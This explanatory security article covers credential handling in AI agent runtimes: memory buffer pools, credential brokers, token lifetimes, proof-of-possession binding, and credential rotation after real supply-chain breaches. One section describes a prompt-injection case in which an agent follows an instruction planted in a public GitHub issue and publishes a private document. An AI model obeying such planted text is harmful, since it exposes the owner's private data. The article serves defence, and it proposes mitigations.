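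A buffer pool hides stored credentials well against a flaw like this. Its pages come directly from the operating system, so the program never reuses them as ordinary heap memory. The attacker might obtain discarded ciphertext, which is useless without the wrapping key. But any header string the program freed without wiping could still leak, and wiping those strings is a simpler remedy than encryption.

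The Ollama flaw reported by Cyera and confirmed in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* exposed live data as well as leftover data. If Ollama had kept its API keys in buffers with guard pages, a read that reached a guard page would have crashed the server instead of returning the key. The pool page in hardware-enclave has no guard pages, so an attacker could have read straight into it.

Neither design would have hidden the prompts. If a tool had printed a GitHub token and the agent had sent that output to Ollama, the token would have been in Ollama's memory as part of a conversation. A buffer pool in the agent runtime can't protect copies in other programs or API keys in environment variables.

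### Misusing a connection without seeing the key

Suppose a broker holds a GitHub token that can read a company's private repositories and write to its public ones. An agent reads a public issue containing a planted instruction to copy a private design document into a comment, and the model follows it. The broker receives a request to api.github.com from the right agent and adds the token. GitHub then publishes the document, so the attacker can read it even though every protection for the credential worked.

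Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Kenney and colleagues rated several threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, but only from 25 to 12 for prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These ratings are their own judgments about their employer's product, yet even they expect the vault to do little about excessive permissions.

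A broker can reduce the risk by checking what a request does as well as where it goes. For an agent that only lists GitHub issues, the broker might allow only GET requests to one repository's issues path. GitHub's GraphQL API uses POST for both reading and writing, so the broker has to examine the request body or block that API.

Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. They also want a person to approve deletions, external publication, permission changes and bulk exports. The approval screen should show the actual request, because a model's summary may be as misleading as the instruction that led to the request.

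An agent with a read-only connection to private files and another connection that can only post public comments can publish the private files, even though each connection looks safe on its own. The operator should therefore decide which connections one session may combine, and start a new session, without the old conversation, for work that needs a different set.

### How far one stolen token reaches

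In 2025, malware on a developer's computer used an AI tool already installed there to search for secrets, and it stole a GitHub token. The attackers used the token to obtain a service account's credentials, then used those credentials to request temporary AWS tokens for a role that deployed software. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) summarizes Google's account of the attack.

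That role could create other roles, so the attackers created one with full administrator rights. They went from one stolen token to control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours, then used that control to copy files and destroy production systems. The short lifetime of the AWS tokens did not stop them, because the new role did not expire with the tokens. Denying the deployment role permission to create administrators would have blocked this path.

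A token can also give access to more repositories than its owner may realize. In November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials from 4,837 accounts to test their access to 61,764 repositories, about 13 per account. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that 10,431 of these tests were in repositories someone else owned. Malware then ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent secrets to the attackers.

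GitHub's fine-grained tokens can limit access to chosen repositories and actions. If the example agent only lists issues in one repository, its token needs only permission to read issues there. A thief who copies that token can read the issues but can't change the code or start a job that has access to cloud credentials.

### A 90-day token and a 15-minute token

Suppose an attacker steals a token at a random moment in its life and nobody notices. A 90-day token has 45 days left on average, while a 15-minute token has seven and a half minutes. The chance that it still works after a delay is:

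*chance = (lifetime − delay) / lifetime*

If the delay is longer than the lifetime, the chance is zero.

| Delay before the thief uses it | 90-day token still works | 15-minute token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | More than 99.99% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 99.98% | Never |
| 60 hours | 97% | Never |
| 30 days, for example in an old crash dump | 67% | Never |

The 60-hour delay comes from an incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Malware in TanStack's packages leaked the company's credentials, and the company replaced the ones it knew about but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the leak to the evening of May 11 and the first misuse to the morning of May 14. The attackers then copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay. A token that expired after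 15 minutes would have been invalid long before anyone tried to use it.

An attacker who works quickly can still do damage in the few minutes before a stolen token expires. Grafana Labs later checked 1,200 repositories for tampering. If copying one takes three seconds, copying them all would take an hour. A stolen 15-minute token would have 7.5 minutes left on average, enough to copy about 150 repositories. One of GitHub's one-hour app tokens would have 30 minutes left on average, enough for 600.

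Getting a new short-lived token often requires a long-lived refresh token. If both are in the runtime's memory, a thief who copies that memory can keep getting new tokens. A broker should therefore hold the refresh token, or the runtime should prove its identity without relying on a stored secret. Even then, an attacker whose code is still running can request a new token every 15 minutes.

### Tokens that need a second key

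A token is much less useful to a thief if it works only together with a private key. DPoP, one of the two main standards for this, works as follows:

1. The runtime creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a message signed with the private key. The login server links the token to a hash of the public key.
3. For each request, the runtime signs a short proof containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. It sends this proof with the token.
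4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof matches the one linked to the token. It also checks the other details and rejects an old proof.

A log that captures all the headers contains both the token and a proof. Someone who reads the log immediately might be able to repeat the request, unless the service remembers which unique numbers it has seen. The proof does not cover the request body, so a thief with an unused proof could change the body.

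The other standard uses mutual TLS. In ordinary HTTPS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The login server links the token to a hash of the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. The client doesn't need to create a separate proof for each request. This method is awkward when a proxy decrypts the traffic, because the client's TLS connection then ends at the proxy, and the service has to trust the proxy's description of the certificate.

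Binding helps only if the private key is harder to steal than the token. If both are on the runtime's heap, one memory image contains both. A security chip is a better place for the key, and hardware-enclave can create a type of signature that DPoP accepts. Code running as the same user could still have the chip sign future-dated proofs and use them later from another machine. A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include a recent random value that the service supplied.

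The main obstacle is still that many services, including GitHub for its personal access tokens, don't check the binding. AWS offers similar protection for its own services, because the client signs each request with a secret key instead of sending the key. A request header left in memory then doesn't reveal the key, but the runtime still has to hold the key in memory to sign requests. For services that support neither approach, the operator has to rely on credentials with narrow permissions and short lifetimes.

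### Rotating credentials while the attacker is watching

Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1, 2026, after an earlier theft from the Trivy project. Some of the old ones still worked, and the attackers used them on March 19 to publish the malicious releases. The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached, 75 Tags Hijacked* (2026) quotes Aqua's Itay Shakury as saying that the rotation "wasn't atomic" and that the attackers may have seen the new tokens. Because Aqua didn't replace all the credentials at once, an attacker with one that still worked may have been able to read the replacements for others. The attackers got in again on March 22, after Aqua's first attempt to contain the attack.

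It is safer to stop the automated jobs and agents, revoke all old credentials, and only then create new ones from a clean machine. This causes an outage. After confirming its breach, Grafana Labs took three and a half hours to suspend all its GitHub applications, and later froze most code changes for more than a week. It moved each repository to a broker that issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions before lifting the freeze on it. A runtime that caches credentials also needs a reload before it can use the new ones.

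Rotating credentials does not undo changes the attacker made to an account. The malware in the November 2026 campaign could change an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it. It could also add a login method to Azure applications so that jobs in the compromised repository could still sign in after the owner replaced every token. Help Net Security advises owners to find and remove these changes in every cloud account the affected jobs could reach.

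### Is encryption inside the process worth it?

A developer could reasonably object that encrypted buffers add a lot of difficult code for little benefit. Malicious code in the process can call the decryption function, and a full memory copy contains everything needed to decrypt the secrets. The thefts from build runners support this objection, since the attackers had access to live processes. Akamai's mistake does too, because a large company with its own protected memory still left half of each key's values outside that memory.

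The largest counts support the usual argument that most leaks come from leftover credentials, not from attackers inside a live process. But encrypting a runtime's memory wouldn't prevent most of the leaks they count, such as the passwords in Claude Code's settings files and the tokens that agent skills print.

The evidence about data left in memory comes from individual cases, which show that the risk is real but not how common it is. The MongoDB flaw is the strongest evidence because attackers exploited it and it returned old heap contents. The crash dump containing 1Password 7's secrets is weaker evidence because it came from the researchers' own test computer. The cases support wiping memory and turning off crash dumps at least as much as they support encryption.

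Encryption is most useful in a runtime that holds many credentials and uses each one rarely, because a faulty read or an incomplete dump is then likely to expose ciphertext without the key. It helps little in a Python runtime that makes constant calls and leaves unwiped copies of a token each time. A developer who has time for only one large change should usually move the credentials to a broker that runs under a separate account. Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited* similarly argues that a single memory flaw in an internet-facing web server process should not be enough to steal the private key.
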